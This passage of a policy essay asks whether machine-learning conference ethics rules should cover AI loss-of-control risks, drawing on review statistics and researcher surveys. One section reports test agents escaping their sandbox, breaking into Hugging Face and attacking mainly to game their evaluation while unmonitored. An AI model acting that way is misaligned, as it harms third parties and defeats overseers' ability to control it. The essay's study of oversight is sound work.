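| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 43 | 22 |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 47 | 52 |
| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 |
| Research integrity | 24 | 47 |

The form had no area for accidents, weapons or the control of AI systems. Some of the 105 ethics reviewers may have known about these subjects, but the organisers could not match them to papers on that basis. A reviewer worried about an agent escaping would probably have chosen "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", which received the most flags. The form gave human rights as its example for that area.

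Bengio and colleagues also described the most common problems, and none involved mass casualties or loss of control. Many papers had too little discussion of technology that could generate fake content for misinformation campaigns, or of facial and voice recognition. Others used datasets that their creators had withdrawn, or showed signs that data labellers had been treated badly. The closest problem to a catastrophic risk was that some teams published attacks on AI systems in public use without properly warning the organisations concerned. A successful attack on a hospital's system could kill people, but the criticism was about disclosure, regardless of how much harm an attack could do.

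The organisers based the seven areas on common issues from 2020 and on their own expectations, and they acknowledged that the list wasn't perfect. A list made this way tends to preserve existing concerns. If nobody flagged loss of control in 2020, the 2021 form was unlikely to mention it, and reviewers then had less reason to think of it. ICML's current six categories have the same headings as the NeurIPS areas, except that ICML leaves out data and algorithm evaluation. ICML probably took them from NeurIPS, so the issues flagged there in 2020 still affect how ICML reviewers classify their concerns in 2026.

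### How consistently reviewers flagged papers

The 2021 conference also included an experiment in which two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The expected overlap by chance was less than one paper, so the committees agreed to some extent. Still, if one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a one in seven chance that the other did too, so whether a paper went to ethics review depended heavily on who read it.

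The ethics reviewers also often disagreed. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35 percent, and they disagreed about whether there was one in about 26 percent. Some of the unnecessary flags came from reviewers who disliked a paper for other reasons, such as poorly presented results. Others were about plagiarism, which the form listed by mistake. Reviewers should have reported it to the program chairs instead.

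In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a sub-category. The organisers had to read all of them to work out the concern, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. A flag therefore didn't need to fit a listed category to get attention. NeurIPS invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers that year, over three times as many as it had recruited in 2021.

Reviewers also missed papers that the organisers thought they should have flagged, so in both years the organisers searched submissions for keywords. In 2021, they looked for withdrawn datasets, surveillance, and the generation of faces or voices. The 2022 search also used topics that had needed extra scrutiny before. Such searches won't find a paper on a new kind of risk unless someone adds the right keywords.

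### What authors wrote in 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required an impact statement in every paper. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in that year's proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words. The paper also cites a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which just under half of respondents had spent less than an hour on their statements.

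Ashurst and colleagues counted words across all the statements and listed the 30 most frequent ones related to societal impact. "Privacy" occurred 403 times, "biases" 334 times and "safety" 202 times. The list doesn't include "extinction", "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human) or "control", but "safety" was the least frequent word on it, so a word could have occurred 200 times and still be missing. The counts also don't show what authors meant. "Autonomous" occurred 240 times, but it could refer to self-driving cars or to AI agents that people can't stop.

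Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the same statements in random order. They used open coding, developing themes as they read instead of starting with a fixed list, and stopped when new statements added no themes. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the results, 24 percent of the sample discussed bias, 21 percent robustness and reliability, 19 percent privacy, 10 percent the environment, 10 percent interpretability (how well people can understand a model), and 6 percent labour.

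None of the themes was extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. This is better evidence than the word counts, because the researchers read each statement in context and would have noticed if many authors had discussed these risks in other words. But it doesn't rule out rare mentions. If one percent of authors had written about loss of control, the sample would have contained about three such statements, perhaps too few for a separate theme.

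Ashurst and colleagues published all the 2020 statements as a dataset and encouraged others to analyse them. Anyone could settle this question for that year by searching the dataset for "loss of control", "catastrophic" and similar terms and reading the results.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI later developed ChatGPT. A discussion of where AI was heading would have been at least as relevant in this paper as in any other at the conference. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis, and the statement had no length limit. Ashurst and colleagues describe it as a detailed discussion of misuse, fairness and energy use, so it seems to have concentrated on harms that other authors were also discussing.

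Other authors limited the scope of their impact statements, so distant risks didn't come up. Some discussed only effects on their technical field, and some only new impacts that their own paper introduced. Others discussed only immediate impacts, for example within the next six months, so they had no reason to mention risks that depend on much more capable systems.

### What authors and ethics reviewers wrote in 2021

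Far fewer NeurIPS papers included an impact statement after the checklist replaced the requirement to write one. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768, or 32.9 percent. To check whether the search had missed any discussion of societal impact, they read twelve of the papers without these phrases and found none.

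The researchers then analysed a random sample of 231 statements, focusing on whether authors took responsibility for possible harms. In 14 percent, authors described malicious users who might, for example, create deepfakes or conduct surveillance. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 11 percent of statements, and had put one into practice in about 2 percent. Extinction, superintelligence and loss of control were not among the themes.

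One paper on predicting molecular properties acknowledged that the work could help people develop biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues noted that this was much more severe than the usual examples of misuse. They argued that authors who mention such a danger without explaining why the benefits outweigh it give readers reason to doubt the value of the work.

The other statement, from a paper on training agents to cooperate with people, suggested fine-tuning the agents on human preference data before deployment to bring them closer to human values. That is a safeguard against misalignment, which could contribute to loss of control, but it doesn't show that the authors expected an agent to escape or resist shutdown.

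Liu and colleagues encouraged authors to think about harm caused by well-intentioned users as well as malicious ones. This would help authors anticipate accidents such as a blackout, but would help less with an escaped agent, whose behaviour no user intended.

The same study covers all 96 public ethics reviews from that year, which concerned 50 papers. About 22 percent raised policy matters, such as missing documents on ethics approval. About 70 percent raised wider issues, including bias, questionable datasets, privacy, surveillance and the environmental cost of large models. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding something to the paper, and only six percent recommended removing anything.

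In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer treated a paper's problem as part of a larger one in its field. These reviews help predict how a flag about a general-purpose method might fare, since the reviewers faced the same difficulty with more familiar harms. One wrote that a paper on generating images "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem" because it advances the field. Another thought that people might misuse a similar method, but didn't consider this a reason to reject the paper, since the concern wasn't unique to it. A third, reviewing what they called a "very 'upstream'" method, still wanted some discussion of its possible applications. Ethics reviewers sometimes asked for a discussion of indirect harm, but they disagreed about how much of it to attribute to a single paper.

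The public reviews aren't representative of all ethics reviews. They cover every accepted paper that went through ethics review, but the reviews of 215 rejected papers are private. Authors responded to 56 of the 96 public reviews (58 percent), and those who responded were always open to at least some of the suggestions. Bengio and colleagues found responses to only 31 percent of the 452 ethics reviews they counted. The two studies may have counted responses differently, but authors whose papers were heading for rejection probably also had less reason to reply. The most serious concerns could be among the private reviews, since a paper with a serious ethical problem is less likely to be accepted.

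### How many ICML authors use the ready-made statement

A search found no study of how many ICML papers have used the ready-made impact statement since 2024. Anyone could count them fairly easily by searching the published papers for the exact wording, though this would miss papers whose authors changed a few words.

In 2020, NeurIPS let authors write that an impact statement wasn't applicable if their work was very theoretical or had no particular application. Ashurst and colleagues read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and counted 185 papers, about 10 percent of the total, as opting out, though 45 of those were judgement calls. The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory, 24 percent for optimisation and 2 percent for applications. Papers on general-purpose methods were therefore among the most likely to opt out, although about three-quarters of them did not.

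ICML's rate could well be higher, because copying the organisers' text may feel less awkward than claiming that the question doesn't apply. But ICML also warns authors about relying on that text, which could lead some to write their own.

Some authors made ICML's argument before ICML turned it into a template. One 2020 statement claimed that any impacts of the paper were "well understood by now". A 2021 statement in a paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, acknowledged general problems with fairness and privacy but said the work was not expected to add to what was already known. Liu and colleagues often found this argument, which they thought let authors treat a problem as beyond the scope of their paper. They recommended stating whether an impact is specific to the paper or common to its field.

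### Why no flag about loss of control appears

One possible explanation is that the rules gave reviewers no clear mandate. This fits 2021 fairly well, because the form had no suitable category and the Code didn't yet have its Safety clause. The 2021 flags therefore can't show how reviewers interpret that clause today. In 2022, reviewers flagged papers despite a missing category, so the lack of a mandate would have discouraged such flags but not prevented them.

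Reviewers and authors may also have been unconcerned because they thought the risk was remote or because it didn't occur to them, and the impact statements don't show which. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscience researchers applying for funding had to list the risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. When interviewed, the applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger impacts had involved specialists from other fields. Machine learning researchers may have left out loss of control for similar reasons, so its absence from their statements is only weak evidence that they considered the risk and dismissed it.

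There may also have been few relevant papers. In 2020, agents that could carry out long computer tasks by themselves were barely a research topic, so reviewers had little to flag as an escape risk. This explanation is weaker for misuse, as the molecule paper shows, and it is weaker now that researchers publish agents that rewrite their own code.

For recent years, the lack of a public record is the most important explanation. A reviewer could have flagged a self-modifying agent at NeurIPS in 2025, and an ethics reviewer could have asked for better containment. Under the NeurIPS rules on publishing reviews, the public might never have learned about either. The available evidence shows that loss of control wasn't a common subject of impact statements in 2020 and 2021, but it doesn't rule out that someone has flagged a paper for it since.

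## Should conference ethics rules cover these risks?

The case for covering loss of control is fairly strong for papers that present AI agents able to act on their own, and weak for papers on general-purpose methods. NeurIPS already covers deliberate misuse and most accidents through its Code, and ICML covers part of the same ground, so the dispute is mainly about systems that escape human control. The argument for covering them has three premises:

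- authors owe readers a discussion of serious harm they can foresee;
- some published work foreseeably contributes to systems that could escape control;
- peer review can act on this at an acceptable cost.

The argument needs all of them, and each is open to serious objections.

### Whether authors owe a discussion of speculative harm

In 2021, Prunkl and colleagues observed that few people denied the need to address AI's ethical and societal challenges, but that there was little agreement on what individual researchers should do. Under the *Ethics Guidelines* of Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which the journal adapted from a NeurIPS text, authors should discuss potential harm from their work and ways to reduce it. The journal cites a 2018 argument by Brent Hecht and colleagues that researchers can no longer "simply assume" their work will benefit the world overall.

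Prunkl and colleagues give a practical reason for putting this duty on authors, who know the technical limits of their methods and are well placed to anticipate applications. If authors describe the risks early, lawmakers have more time to respond before a technology spreads. The team that built an agent knows which commands it can run and what happened when someone told it to stop, which legislators would otherwise have to guess.

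One objection to covering loss of control is that it is speculative. TMLR tells authors to avoid "excessive speculation". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that people can "prove or disprove them". In the same article, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that an AI system could easily turn the design of a deadly virus into a real one, because the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right and one misplaced piece can ruin the result.

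Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, takes seriously the risk from AI systems that design better systems, which then design better ones still. He thinks today's systems make this plausible, but argues that we "do not even have clear frameworks" for thinking about the likely outcomes. If a specialist lacks such a framework, an author with half a page for societal impacts probably won't produce one.

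However, TMLR only rules out excessive speculation. In the same guidelines, it asks authors to consider whether applications could "cause serious accidents", which requires some speculation. Khlaaf's standard is also a stronger objection to predictions than to disclosures. Nobody can test today whether AI will kill everyone within ten years, but a team can test whether its agent stops on command. A report that the agent kept working after the stop command in 4 of 100 trials would be a falsifiable claim about control.

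The severity of the harm matters too. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to ten expected deaths, and nobody would excuse an author for failing to mention ten certain deaths. But no one can calculate such a probability for loss of control, so any expected death toll would rest on an invented number. Severity is a good reason for authors to look harder for specific dangers in their work, but it doesn't give them anything useful to write if they find none.

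Another objection is that the duty belongs to someone else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks were each more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts assigned the highest responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, such as governments and standards bodies. Their view does little to excuse authors from telling readers what could go wrong, which is a much smaller duty than preventing it. Some conference authors also work for those developers.

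### What researchers think of the risk

A harm is easier to call foreseeable if many of the people who publish at these conferences take it seriously. The best evidence on whether they do comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. It received 2,052 responses (about 10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

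In its latest survey, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents to the 2023 survey, which used the wording "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

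Readers should treat these numbers with some caution. The question isn't limited to loss of control, since people could also use AI to cause extinction deliberately. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed the 2023 question. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

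Only 10 percent of those invited responded, so the results also depend on who chose to answer. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, an audience that had chosen to attend gave an average answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question. AI Impacts invited researchers based on where they had published, which should make its sample less one-sided. But those who worry about AI may still have been more likely to reply, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

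The respondents also disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the 25th percentile estimate was 1 percent and the 75th was 25 percent, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". This disagreement is a fair reason to distrust any single estimate, but a weaker reason to call the harm unforeseeable, since about half of the respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance.

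AI Impacts also asked researchers how concerned they were about particular scenarios over the next thirty years, and loss of control ranked well below more familiar problems.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
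| Authoritarian governments use AI to control people | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |
| An AI system causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Other surveys also rank it low. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question, according to Portfolio. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, 37.9 percent thought malicious use was the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2 percent chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue goals contrary to human intentions. In the 272-expert study, weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8 percent, when the experts named their top three concerns, according to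 IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Still, a low rank doesn't mean researchers dismiss the risk. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent of respondents in the Cybernews poll found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, but Portfolio makes the same point about the larger surveys. Someone can think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still worry more about other problems day to day.

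Authors don't all have to discuss the same harms, so ethics rules can cover loss of control even though it isn't among researchers' greatest worries. Deepfakes are relevant to a paper on generating faces, and loss of control is relevant to a paper on self-modifying agents, regardless of which the field as a whole considers worse.

### From the field to a single paper

The survey figures are about AI as a whole, so an author could accept all of them and still deny that one more paper makes a difference. The link between a single paper and the risk is clearest in research on self-improving systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Mendel Gödel Machine*, for example, present self-modifying agents, so the risk can be seen without tracing a long path through other people's work.

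This research is also no longer fringe. ICML 2026 hosted a workshop on "AI with Recursive Self Improvement", according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Researchers remain divided over whether self-improving systems could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster pace. But since ICML hosted a workshop on the subject, it can hardly treat the risks as outside the scope of machine learning research.

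Conference ethics rules can't cover work that is never submitted, which seriously limits what they can achieve. Portfolio reports that the leading AI companies have been publishing less and less at the venues AI Impacts surveyed. If one of them builds a system that nobody can control, the decisive methods may never appear in a conference paper. A sceptic could argue that the most dangerous work therefore happens elsewhere and that the rules would only burden academics. But companies can use published methods too. If a team publishes a way for agents to repair their own code, even companies that publish nothing can use it.

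The objection is more convincing for small improvements to general-purpose methods. A company might have found the same improvement a few months later, and harm is hard to attribute to one paper because, as NeurIPS noted in 2023, impact often comes from many papers together. TMLR acknowledges this difficulty and still expects a discussion. That seems reasonable if authors can explain where a line of research is heading, but reviewers still couldn't use it to judge how much one faster optimiser contributes to the risk.

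### What the break-in at Hugging Face shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them so they could outwit it.

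The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in while it was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI and METR later described gaps in the company's testing procedures. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

After this break-in, authors can no longer dismiss every kind of escape as speculative. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) cites it as an example of a wider concern that AI systems may make dangerous or illegal decisions while pursuing goals people gave them. An author who connects an agent to the internet and has it solve hacking tasks should now foresee that it might attack the wrong target. The incident doesn't show that extinction is likely, and whether it was loss of control in the strict sense depends on how readily OpenAI could have stopped the agents once it noticed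 them.

The break-in is also much weaker evidence about academic papers than about companies. The agents were OpenAI's own, and none of these news reports links the break-in to a conference paper. OpenAI's models must have built on published research to some extent, but so does harmless software such as spam filters. To show that a particular paper contributed, someone would have to show that the break-in would have been less likely without it.

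The incident is more useful as a warning about experiments. A university team that tests agents on hacking tasks could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale and harm a company that never agreed to take part. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) treats the effects of research on non-participants as an ethical issue separate from the later uses of the results. The NeurIPS rules on the research process don't cover such effects.

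The break-in also shows a weakness of relying on authors to report problems. OpenAI's researchers couldn't have disclosed an escape they hadn't noticed. A reviewer might therefore learn more by asking how a team monitored its agents than whether anything went wrong.

### Whether peer review is the right tool

Ashurst and colleagues sort ethical issues in machine learning into research integrity, harm from the research process, and the downstream consequences of later applications. They argue that these issues have different causes and need different mechanisms. If organisers introduce a rule without making its aim clear, authors may not know how to comply, and it is hard to judge whether the rule works. A rule can also make a related problem worse. For example, methods that protect the privacy of people in a study might enable research that others later use to invade people's privacy.

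This is a good argument against adding a single line about loss of control and expecting it to deal with every version of the risk. An agent that escapes during an experiment is a problem of the research process, and peer review comes too late to prevent it and can't undo the damage. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors have already finished their research when they submit a paper, whereas funders and institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies on human subjects, step in much earlier. At most, authors who expect questions about containment may take more care beforehand.

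An earlier check would be better for dangerous experiments. Ashurst and colleagues mention a proposal by Bernstein and colleagues to make review by an ethics and society board part of funding applications. The board would consider researchers' responsibilities to society at large. But a company that pays for its own research doesn't have to apply for a grant, and a conference may be the first outside body to ask its researchers about the risks. The two checks could therefore complement each other.

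One objection to covering loss of control is that reviewers lack expertise. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) surveyed reviewers and chairs at ICML 2026. Of the 1,414 people who answered a question about their PhD, 35.8 percent didn't have one and another 18.2 percent had received theirs since 2024. Respondents volunteered, so the shares among all reviewers may differ. A PhD is also a poor measure of expertise here, because someone with twenty years of experience in optimisation theory may know nothing about containing agents, while a doctoral student may build them every day. An ordinary reviewer only has to recognise that a paper needs a closer look, and an ethics reviewer can have more specialised knowledge.

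Disagreement among reviewers is harder to deal with. The lower and upper quartile estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey were 1 percent and 25 percent, and two reviewers that far apart might ask very different things of the same authors. NeurIPS reviewers have already been inconsistent in flagging more familiar harms. According to Prunkl and colleagues, even institutional review boards vary widely in their decisions, although their task is much better defined.

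Prunkl and colleagues describe such a disagreement in 2015 at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. A paper submitted there measured internet censorship by collecting data through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After a long debate, the conference committee published the paper with an opening statement about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues argue that the case shows ethical oversight can suffer when a research community hasn't yet agreed on its norms. But the committee was still able to publish the disputed work and warn readers about it.

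Reviewers can also agree that a paper should explain how its agent was contained even if they disagree about how likely a disaster is. They would need much more agreement to reject the paper because it might contribute to one. Peer review is therefore better suited to asking for information than to deciding which research is too dangerous to publish.

### The benefits and costs for authors and readers

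Prunkl and colleagues expected four benefits from the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. Authors might anticipate risks earlier. Researchers and policymakers could then act on those risks, for instance by developing safeguards or changing the direction of research. Writing the statements could make researchers more aware of their work's effects. The statements could also show where the field agrees and disagrees about risks.

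The last benefit could be unusually large for loss of control. The best current evidence of what conference authors think comes from a survey that only one in ten invited researchers answered. Specific statements in papers about agents would show which dangers the agents' builders had observed and which precautions they had taken.

Possible drawbacks include uninformative, misleading or overly speculative statements. Researchers could resent the extra work, or treat ethics as a box to tick at the end of a project. Prunkl and colleagues also worry about dividing the research community, and about trivialising ethics by implying that a short statement can fully anticipate a technology's consequences.

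For papers on agents, the most serious of these drawbacks seems to be a false sense of security. If authors write that their agent ran safely in a sandbox, readers may assume that it is also safe outside one. Reviewers can reduce this danger by asking authors to state what they didn't test. For a paper on a general-purpose method, the more likely result is another standard paragraph that nobody reads, which is a good reason not to require one in every paper.

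The rules could also discourage safety research if reviewers flag papers for using alarming words. A team that studies how models resist shutdown would then face more questions than a team that makes agents more capable without mentioning control, and might publish elsewhere. That would be perverse, especially as 72 percent of respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey wanted more AI safety research.

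This risk depends largely on what triggers the duty. If the trigger is what a system can do, a capabilities team has to answer the same questions as a safety team, and the safety team will usually find them easier because it has already studied the problem. But reviewers may react to the wording of an abstract regardless of the rules, so some risk remains.

### Whether extreme risks draw attention from present harms

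Some critics think even a well-designed rule would direct attention to the wrong problems. As Scientific American reported, they argue that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts from risks AI already poses, such as discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes a related concern, that fear of an AI disaster could lead to regulation that favours large technology companies over smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will influence all the information people receive.

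If every author had to write about extinction, many would spend less time on biased data or surveillance, and ethics reviewers would have less time for those problems too. This objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only to agents able to act on their own. A paper about a self-modifying agent might have no personal data to discuss, and asking about the agent's permissions wouldn't take space from anything more important.

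Present and future harms are also harder to separate than the objection suggests. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He may be wrong, but his concern isn't about the distant future. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on societal-scale AI risks, told the L.A. Times that people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. Delegating such decisions is close to passive loss of control and is already a human rights problem.

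LeCun's concern matters more if conferences go beyond asking authors to discuss risks. If they made authors withhold code and models because of remote risks, companies that already keep their systems secret would lose little, while academics and smaller companies would lose access to research they depend on. Asking for a paragraph on how an agent was tested and how to stop it would not restrict that access.

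## What would an amendment have to say?

An amendment would have to specify which papers it applies to and what their authors must do. The case for covering loss of control is strongest for agents that can act on their own, so a well-drafted amendment would require the team with the self-improving agent to explain how people can supervise and stop it. The amendment would not apply to the optimiser paper. It might require the safety researchers to explain how they contained their deceptive model. It wouldn't need to add anything for the drug-discovery model, because both conferences' rules already cover deadly misuse. Someone who thinks every advance in capabilities brings a catastrophe closer would want to cover the optimiser too, but wording broad enough to do that would also cover a large share of all submissions.

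### Wording that others have already written

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing professional society, adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. In section 2.5, ACM (2018) calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If a system's "future risks cannot be reliably predicted", professionals must keep reassessing them as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed".

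Section 2.5 imposes a duty when risks are unpredictable, whereas ICML's clause on general-purpose methods lets authors write less about a risk if it is speculative. Section 2.5 fits the self-improving agent well, since nobody on the team has read all of its code. But it is about deployment, and most conference authors don't deploy anything. It would also be too broad as a trigger, because few people could reliably predict the future risks of any large model.

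The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has the same section in its own code, and its reviewers already use it. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* lists a failure to consider possible risks under section 2.5 as an example of an ethical issue. The guidelines tell reviewers to describe each issue in terms of the code or, if they can't, to ask whether the community agrees that it is an issue. A reviewer who can cite an explicit clause can skip that question.

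ACL Rolling Review also defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. The optimiser would pass that standard because making training cheaper is normal research. But self-modifying agents would also pass once enough people built them, even though they would be just as risky as before.

Even a recently written code may not address these risks. ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, drafted its code in February 2026 and drew indirectly on ACM's. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) tells participants to avoid harm and to minimise threats to "health, safety, personal security, and privacy", and the conference may refuse any work that violates the code. The code doesn't mention catastrophes or loss of control, and it omits ACM's sentence on unpredictable systems.

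### The fifteen questions of the x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) offer a much more detailed model in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Their "x-risk sheet" is a questionnaire about existential risks, which they define as risks that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Eight questions are about a paper's long-term effect on advanced AI, six are about the balance between safety and general capabilities, and the last is open-ended. Authors write short answers to some questions and tick boxes for others.

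The sheet is for safety research, so much of it assumes that the paper makes AI safer. Its first question is how the work is "intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI systems". The optimiser paper was not intended to reduce those risks, so if a conference required an answer, the researchers would invent benefits.

Question 10 would work better for other papers. Authors answer it by naming one way in which their work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". Hendrycks and Mazeika answer it for a paper that uses text adventure games to test whether agents behave morally. In two sentences, they explain that the team modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently, so that the experiments would finish in a reasonable time, and that this contributed slightly to general capabilities.

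Question 12 asks whether the work helps with any of about twenty goals, including "efficiency", "planning", "optimization" and "recursive self-improvement". That list is harmless as a reason to tick a box on a voluntary sheet, but it is too long to be a trigger for ethics review because it would flag a large share of the papers at either conference.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also object to requiring "a direct link" between research and a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems often have indirect and diffuse causes. They were defending safety research with indirect benefits, but the same reasoning applies to research with indirect dangers. It is a fair criticism of the phrases "direct path" in the NeurIPS checklist and "directly associated" in ICML's rules. But a drafter would still need a limit, because a rule that counted every contributing factor would cover a paper on an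 optimiser and the earlier paper it improved on.

### A note on what "safety" means

The mildest option would be to leave the Code as it is and add a note on how reviewers should read it. The note could go in the reviewer guidelines, where NeurIPS in 2023 called its list of negative impacts "non-exhaustive".

> *Illustration:* "Safety" in the Code of Ethics includes the risk that people lose control of an AI system, even if nobody intends this.

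A reviewer of the self-improving agent could then cite the note instead of arguing about whether "can be used to harm" covers harm that no user wanted. Nothing would change for the drug-discovery model. The note would cover the safety study, but its authors already have to consider misuse, so the extra work would be small.

The note wouldn't settle the dispute over the optimiser, because it doesn't define "their technology".

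A note is also easy to lose, as happened with the principle of "Governable AI". Even with the note, authors would only have to consider the risk.

### A ninth area in the NeurIPS Code

NeurIPS could instead add a ninth area to the eight the Code lists under societal impact. This would last longer than a note, and authors could read it before they start their experiments.

An amendment could include a clause on human control, such as "Researchers who present an AI system that acts without step-by-step human approval should report how people can monitor and stop it, and what happened when they tried."

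An amendment should require researchers to report shutdown tests, because a reviewer can see at once whether a paper reports one but can't tell whether the researchers considered shutdown.

Some evidence suggests that a duty to report suits peer review better than a duty to change the research. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that were rejected or withdrawn. It found 446 public resubmissions. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17 percent, had different methods or procedures. The study can't count teams that gave up a project because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of ethics review. Still, it suggests that authors revise their text much more readily than their research.

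The sample text covers the self-improving agent and the agent that automates AI research. It doesn't cover the optimiser or the drug-discovery model, because neither acts on anything. It covers the safety study only if the deceptive model is an agent. In that case, a team that studies deception should have no trouble describing its monitoring.

An amendment that covers any system acting without human approval would also cover chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners. Adding "outside a closed test environment" would exclude the chess programs, but it would also exempt papers on self-modifying agents that were tested in a sandbox, and the rule is most useful for those papers. It would be better to list the abilities that make an agent hard to control.

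### A checklist question and its trigger

A question in the paper checklist would be harder to ignore than a clause in the Code. According to the template reproduced in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist, shows the answers to both ordinary and ethics reviewers, and publishes the final checklist with the paper.

An amendment could read, "Does the paper present an AI system that can rewrite its own program, copy itself, carry out AI research or act in the physical world without a person approving each step? If so, describe the limits on its access, how people can stop it, and what the authors did not test."

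The trigger is the list of abilities in the first sentence. Recent proposals contain several alternatives. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want stricter rules for papers that claim a highly capable model is safe enough. A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, or more than 10²⁶, as in SB 53. It also counts, whatever its size, if the paper presents evidence of any of four dangerous capabilities:

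- helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- carrying out cyberattacks autonomously;
- replicating itself;
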